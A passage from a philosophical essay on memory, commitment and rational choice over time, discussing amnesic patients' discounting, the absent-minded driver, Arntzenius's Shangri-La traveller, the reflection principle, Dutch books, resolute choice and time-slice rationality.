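today, where k measures how steeply the person discounts. Someone who can't decide between $40 now and $100 in 90 days has a k of 1/60. If that person's preferences stay the same, $100 in 180 days should be worth $25 to them now.

One might expect hippocampal damage to make people impatient. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* describes experiments in which rats with such damage discounted the future more steeply than other rats. In people, the damage impairs the ability to imagine the future, and some researchers think a reward seems worth waiting for because people imagine it.

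The results in patients don't fit this expectation. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* summarises work by Kwan and colleagues, who found that people with hippocampal amnesia made fairly normal choices about future rewards although they couldn't imagine future events in any detail. A later study also found that patients discounted future rewards about as much as healthy people. When the researchers prompted both groups to imagine spending the money, healthy people became more willing to wait, but the patients did not.

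People therefore seem to keep a preference for how to balance now and later even without memories of particular events. An agent would need this preference to be stable in order to regenerate its plan, but the evidence doesn't show that it is. A patient could discount at a normal rate on the day of the test and at a different rate a week later. Measuring stability would require asking the same patient the same questions many times. Patients with amnesia would be unusually good subjects for this, because a healthy person can seem consistent just by remembering the previous answer.

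Memory may make choices less stable. *A fragile effect* reports an experiment in which 55 people chose between sooner and later rewards, with and without recalling happy episodes from their lives. Recalling these episodes made people more patient on one measure, with 35 of the 55 shifting in that direction, but the difference wasn't significant on another measure, based on the discount rate k. If the effect is real, a person's choice depends partly on which memory is in mind, and someone without such memories wouldn't be influenced this way.

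Stable preferences of this kind don't guarantee a stable plan. Suppose the person with a k of 1/60 is offered $45 in 360 days or $100 in 450 days. These are worth about $6.40 and $11.80 today, so the person plans to wait for the $100. After 360 days, the $45 is available immediately and the $100 is worth only $40, so the person takes the $45, even though the formula and the value of k haven't changed. Someone who remembers deciding to wait may be able to stick to that decision. To follow the same plan, a patient who has forgotten it would have to ask which option looked better a year ago rather than which looks better now.

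The question in each of these choices also contains all the information the patient needs. In a gambling game where players must learn over many rounds which cards pay best, the results of earlier rounds have to leave some trace. A patient who chooses normally between $40 and $100 might still be unable to learn such a game.

### Asking the same question again

In transient global amnesia, a person suddenly stops forming new memories, usually for a few hours, and then recovers. During an attack, patients still know who they are, but they typically ask the same questions over and over, such as where they are and how they got there, because they forget the answers within minutes.

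When a patient with amnesia repeats a question, it is about as close as ordinary life comes to putting the same mind in the same situation twice. The patient doesn't remember asking before, so the repetition comes from their mind and surroundings, which have hardly changed. This gives some support to the assumption that an agent whose memory is erased will reason the same way again.

The support is limited, because asking where one is takes much less reasoning than working out the 2/3 coin. Repetition is also the most striking thing about these patients, so observers are likely to notice repeated questions and overlook remarks made only once. And the patients repeat their questions only minutes apart, in the same room and often in the same anxious mood. A driver may reach his second exit tired, in the rain, or after bad news, and we can't tell from the repeated questions how much would have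 to change to produce a different answer.

If people do repeat themselves this closely, this repetition would help them when their choices have to match, but not when they have to randomise. A driver who tried to choose at random in his head might make the same choice at both exits, so a forgetful person has more reason than most to flip a coin.

Like the driver, people with amnesia usually keep most of their general knowledge, such as what money is and how roads work. But they also keep many habits and can often acquire new ones through practice, without remembering the practice. When a patient makes the same choice twice, the patient may have reasoned it out again, or the choice may have become a habit. It is hard to tell which from the choice alone, and studies of hippocampal amnesia usually have only a handful of patients, whose injuries differ.

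## The traveller to Shangri-La: whether an earlier decision still binds

The driver knows no more about the road when he reaches an exit than he did in the bar. In 2003 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a traveller who learns something important on the way and then loses that knowledge. Schwarz quotes the story in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*. An ancient law lets visitors enter Shangri-La only if they will no longer know, once inside, which path they took. The guardians toss a fair coin and send the traveller by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. They leave her memory alone if she comes by the mountains, but if she comes by the sea, they replace her memory of the journey with one of the mountains as she enters. She knows all this from the start.

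Before the toss, she gives the mountains a probability of 1/2. On the mountain road she can see where she is, so she is certain. When she walks through the gate, her probability returns to 1/2. She remembers the mountains, but she would remember them whichever way she had come, so the memory doesn't favour either route. She now seems no better placed than someone who knows only that the coin was fair. She has lost her certainty even though nobody has altered her memory and she hasn't made a mistake.

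### Three views of one bet

Suppose that once she is inside, someone offers her a ticket that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if she came by the mountains. Whether she thinks the ticket is worth buying depends on when she considers it.

| Where she judges the ticket | Probability of mountains | Expected gain from buying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1/2 | −0.1 |
| On the mountain road | 1 | +0.4 |
| On the sea road | 0 | −0.6 |
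| In Shangri-La | 1/2 | −0.1 |

Before the toss she plans to refuse, and in Shangri-La she does refuse. On the mountain road, however, she wishes she were going to buy, and she is right that buying would gain her 0.4 on this journey.

If she is choosing a policy, it seems right to judge it from the standpoint before the toss. Once inside Shangri-La, she can't tell which road she took, so she will buy after both journeys or after neither. Over ten typical journeys, always buying gains 0.4 on each of the five by mountain and loses 0.6 on each of the five by sea, for a total loss of 1. The traveller on the mountain road can object that she isn't on the sea road, and that refusing only protects her from a loss she now knows won't happen.

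In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz accepts both judgements. A traveller who wants accurate beliefs should plan before the toss to arrive half sure that she came by the mountains, and should plan on the mountain road to arrive certain of it. She can foresee that she will regret the first plan, but he doesn't count this against it, because she will have more information by then. He then imagines engineers building a robot that will make the journey and have its memory of the route wiped at the gate. If the coin lands heads, the most accurate robot is one that arrives certain that it came by the mountains. But the engineers don't know how the coin will land, so they should build one that arrives unsure. According to Schwarz, their ignorance matters to which design is best because people judge whether beliefs are rational from the standpoint of someone who knows no particular facts about the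 journey. By that standard the engineers' design is the right one, but a traveller who can see the mountains may ask why she should adopt their standpoint.

A more practical reply is that her extra knowledge helps only if some effect of it gets through the gate. If she could carry in an instruction to buy, but carried none after coming by sea, she would average 0.2 a journey. But she could then tell from the instruction which way she had come.

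The guardians could prevent this by also giving the sea traveller whatever beliefs and instructions she would have brought from the mountains. In *What if I went by the Sea?*, Schwarz considers a version in which they give sea travellers the belief that they came by the mountains, and the coin sends nine travellers in ten by the sea. A traveller who keeps the belief she arrives with will always think she came by the mountains. If she buys the ticket every time, she loses 5 over ten typical journeys, while a traveller who judges by the odds of the coin refuses it and loses nothing.

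### Deferring to a later self

The traveller is also a counterexample to a principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, called reflection. It concerns an agent's beliefs about its own future beliefs:

P₁(A | P₂(A) = r) = r,

where P₁ is the agent's probability now and P₂ its probability later. An agent that is certain it will give rain a probability of 0.7 tomorrow should therefore give it 0.7 today. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, generalises this to agents who don't know what they will believe. Provided they are sure of remaining rational, their present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they may hold later. A patient who thinks a test equally likely to move her to 0.9 or to 0.3 should be at 0.6 now. Pruss notes that this follows from a mathematical property of agents who keep updating on new information, whose probabilities form a martingale,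 a sequence in which the expected next value is always the present one.

Before the toss, the traveller satisfies the reflection principle. Her credence that she will take the mountain road is 1/2, which matches both the average of her possible credences on the road (1 or 0) and her later credence inside Shangri-La (1/2). But once she is on the mountain road, she is certain that her credence will soon be 1/2, so reflection requires it to be 1/2 already, even though she can see the mountains.

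Van Fraassen defended reflection with a Dutch book. Rescorla (2016) reports in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some philosophers find reflection so implausible that they conclude something must be wrong with Dutch books whose bets are spread over time. Briggs separates Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that don't, and thinks the timing of the bets isn't what matters.

A Dutch book against the traveller supports Briggs's distinction. On the mountain road, a bookmaker charges her 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if she goes by the mountains. Inside Shangri-La, he charges her 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if she came by the sea, and he settles both when she leaves. She buys both, spends 1.3 and collects 1. If he offers the same tickets to sea travellers, they turn down the first and gain 0.6 on the second, so before the toss her expected gain from dealing with him is 0.15.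 Only someone who already knows that the coin landed heads can see a certain loss. That loss results from losing information at the gate, and it doesn't show that she reasons badly at any stage.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) reply to Arntzenius in *Stopping to Reflect*, using the idea of a stopping time, which is a time the agent can recognise when it comes. The arrival of the first bus of the evening is a stopping time for someone who has been waiting since the afternoon. The arrival of the last bus isn't, if she has no timetable, because when it comes she can't tell that there won't be another. In their analysis, Reflection can fail when "later" is not a stopping time, even if the agent loses no information and updates on new information in the ordinary way.

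The driver has this problem. In the bar, he gives a probability of 2/3 to reaching home or the motel. At an exit, if he is a thirder, he gives it 0.8. He is certain in the bar that he will reach the first exit and be at 0.8 there, so reflection would have him start at 0.8. He would then pay 0.75 in the bar for a ticket that pays 1 if he gets past the first exit, though it is worth only 0.67. By the first exit he has forgotten nothing about the journey, but he can't tell that it is the first. His 0.8 is an average of 2/3, which would be right at the first exit, and 1, which would be right at the second. If someone told him where he was, he would go back to 2/3. (The discrepancy doesn't arise for a halfer.)

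The traveller's case is the reverse. She can't miss her arrival in Shangri-La, so it is a stopping time, but by then she has lost some of her earlier information. In both cases the later self knows less than the earlier self about something relevant, and the earlier self has no reason to defer to the later one.

### Whether the driver can commit himself

Milano and Perea conclude from the failure of reflection that the driver can't rationally commit himself to any plan. By their method, he should continue with probability 0.53 when he sees an exit. If he binds himself in the bar to the 2/3 coin, he will regret it on the road, but if he binds himself to 0.53, he chooses a plan that he considers worse at the time.

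People usually bind themselves to a plan because they expect to become irrational. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would overpower his judgment. Someone who expects to stay rational and forget nothing doesn't need to bind herself, since she will still want to follow her plan. Milano and Perea's driver expects to stay rational but still disagree with his later self. They argue that he can't settle the disagreement by deferring to that later self, because he may have two later selves on the road, one at each exit.

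The payoffs count against this conclusion. The 2/3 coin earns the driver about 0.06 a night more than the 0.53 coin. Suppose the bar sells a lock that fixes his coin at 2/3 for the night and costs 0.03. If he buys it, he still averages more than he would by choosing at the exits as Milano and Perea recommend. They accept that a driver who has to choose in the bar, and can't change his mind later, should choose 2/3. The lock puts him in that position and leaves him better off, so it is hard to see why buying it would be irrational.

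They also say that committing to 2/3 would expose him to a Dutch book, but he can toss the 2/3 coin and still hold the beliefs that protect him from the bookmaker.

The driver and the traveller both regret their plans, but the driver's regret deserves less weight. He regrets his plan because he has lost track of where he is, while the traveller regrets hers on the mountain road because she has learned how the coin landed.

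Being able to bind oneself isn't always an advantage. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a causal reasoner who remembers everything and can expect $125 by making two choices one at a time, but only $75 by choosing a plan for both together. This happens because a predictor foresees what the reasoner will do and fills a box accordingly. Nobody is predicting the driver, so a lock can't hurt him in this way.

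### What a forgotten decision is worth

A real driver has no lock and can rely only on his decision. In *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, Ferrero (2006) asks how a decision can affect what someone does later. A lecturer wants to spill ink in tomorrow's class to illustrate a point. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk at the right moment. She could hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill the ink. Or she could decide to spill it, and then do so because she decided to.

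Memory loss affects these methods differently. The pill would work even if she forgot everything. The threat works only if she knows about it tomorrow, though she needn't remember arranging it. The decision appears to work only if she has some memory of making it, and even that may not be enough. Ferrero quotes Sartre's example of a gambler who has sworn never to gamble again. Back at the table, he remembers his resolution clearly but finds that nothing prevents him from playing.

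Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended resolute choice, the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan because one adopted it, even if one would choose differently when deciding afresh. Gauthier requires, roughly, that the agent still be doing better by following the plan than it would have done without one. A resolute driver who remembers choosing the 2/3 coin therefore tosses it and ignores any argument for a different coin. A driver who has forgotten his resolution can't be resolute in this way. He could work out what he would have resolved and do that, but then he would be choosing updatelessly, and it wouldn't matter whether he had ever made the resolution.

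Michael Bratman's planning theory relies less on the authority of the past. People have little time to think and a lot to coordinate, so they need intentions that they don't keep reconsidering. These intentions can still be revoked. In a passage Ferrero quotes, Bratman says it would often be "folly to stick rigidly" with one in the face of new and relevant information. The theory plausibly treats the driver and the traveller differently. The driver expected to reach an exit, so he should keep to his plan. The traveller learns something new from the result of the coin toss, so she may reconsider. But an agent that has forgotten its plan can't rely on it, so it has to deliberate whether or not it has time.

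Ferrero himself thinks that genuine decisions depend on reasons that stay the same over time. The lecturer can rely on her memory of having thought the matter through because the case for spilling the ink will be as good tomorrow as it is today. This view offers a forgetful agent more than the other two do, because if the reasons haven't changed, the agent can go through them again and lose only the time this takes. The driver has a difficulty because he may weigh the same reasons differently at the bar and at the exit.

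On the opposite view, an earlier decision has no authority at all. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden compares Frank, a physicist who changes his interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence, with a conference of physicists who disagree. Only Frank seems irrational, but Hedden says this is just because the physicists probably have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does throughout the day, they too ought to agree. Hedden concludes that what someone should believe now doesn't depend directly on what she believed before, and that her past opinions count in the same way as other people's. In one of his arguments, a machine destroys a woman in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. He says that to know what a copy should believe, we need to know its evidence, but not whether it is the same person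 as the woman.

Sarah Moss calls the corresponding view of knowledge and belief time-slice epistemology. On this view, the traveller's credence once inside should be 1/2, because her evidence there supports it, and what she knew on the road is irrelevant. Hedden replaces reflection with a principle of deferring to anyone one regards as an expert. This also explains why, on the road, she shouldn't defer to her later self at the gate, who will be less informed. The blog post *person moments make sense of anthropics* likewise treats a past self's beliefs as just another source of information.

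If we extend Hedden's approach to action, an agent that has forgotten a decision has lost only advice. If it remembers the decision, it should weigh it as it would a suggestion from a stranger with the same goals and information. Hedden expects a person's beliefs to cohere over time anyway, as a by-product of being rational at each moment. Plans can cohere this way when one option is best, but the approach fails when an agent must choose the same one of two equally good options twice, because both choices can be rational even if they differ.

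### Rules for a process

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, objects that the time-slice view is wrong about what rules about change over time are for. Hedden pictures someone who wakes up with certain evidence and asks what to believe, and Schwarz grants that it is unclear why an old opinion she can't recall should matter to her. But Schwarz replies that the rules govern how a state of mind should develop, so they apply to the whole process. If you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out, you should think that one is left, which assumes you ought to have kept the information about the first two. A creature made of one-second segments of different rational people would hardly count as a rational agent, or as an agent at all.

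He tests his view on a case similar to Shangri-La. A treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest. You look inside the red one on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, the experimenter puts you that night into the state you would have been in if that chest had been empty. On Wednesday you therefore seem to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is.

If only genuine memories counted as evidence, a bookmaker could exploit you. If the treasure is in the blue chest, both your memories are genuine and you should be confident of blue. If it is in the red chest, only your memory of the empty green chest is genuine, so you should give blue a probability of 1/2. If it is in the green chest, only your memory of the empty red chest is genuine, and you should again give blue 1/2. Your probability for blue would therefore rise from 1/3 wherever the treasure is, and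 the bookmaker could sell you a bet against blue on Sunday and buy it back for less on Wednesday.

Schwarz says that ideally you would still know on Wednesday what you had seen, but no design can achieve this, because the erasure removes any difference that the treasure made. He prefers to read the rules of rationality as instructions for building an agent, and the best possible agent would stay at a probability of 1/3 for each chest. If the guardians' treatment of the sea traveller is equally thorough, then by the same reasoning she arrives at 1/2 and refuses the ticket, as she planned before the toss. On this reading, a past decision doesn't have to give the agent a reason when it acts, because having a plan means being disposed to act on it, and that disposition can outlast the memory of how it arose.

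### Notes and commitments

Grünbaum argues in *Memory and Commitment to Do* that a written note can't replace what is lost when someone forgets a decision. Someone who stops for lunch while assembling a wardrobe can resume the job without deciding again. She is still committed to it, so she doesn't have to recall her commitment as a fact about herself. The memory that makes this possible differs from remembering an event or a piece of information.

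His example of someone without it is Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form lasting memories and leaves himself notes. A note reading "Find him and kill him" could be a plan, a record of something already done, or an order meant for someone else. Even if Shelby reads it correctly, he learns only what an earlier self wanted, and he still has to decide whether to do it. Grünbaum adds that storing the same note inside Shelby's head wouldn't help.

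*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference paper, uses this distinction to argue against models in which an agent chooses only its next step and memory just supplies facts and values. Its example is an unpleasant task due by Friday. The agent can put the task off each day from Monday to Thursday, at a growing risk that something will prevent it from being done. People can plan to do such a task early and then do it. The paper considers and rejects three ways these models might explain that: the task wasn't that unpleasant, the agent adopts a higher-level policy because of the growing risk, or the agent simulates acting early and stores the whole sequence. The higher-level policy looks the most promising, but if the agent keeps to it on Tuesday without recalculating its value, the policy is hard to distinguish from an intention.

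Whether the driver treats an earlier decision as a note or a commitment can change his expected payoff. Suppose he finds a card on the dashboard that reads "continue with probability 2/3". If he treats it as information, he may redo the calculation at the exit, get 0.53 by Milano and Perea's method, and throw the card away. If he is still committed, he continues with probability 2/3 without recalculating.

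Grünbaum's argument doesn't show that the driver must remember this particular commitment. Shelby's notes fail partly because they are so short, and a card that gave the date, the purpose and the calculation would leave less to interpret. The driver would still have to decide whether to obey it, but he could have settled that long ago by making a habit of following any card in his own handwriting. People with amnesia often keep habits of this kind. One general commitment could then replace the many particular ones he forgets, as long as nobody can forge the cards.
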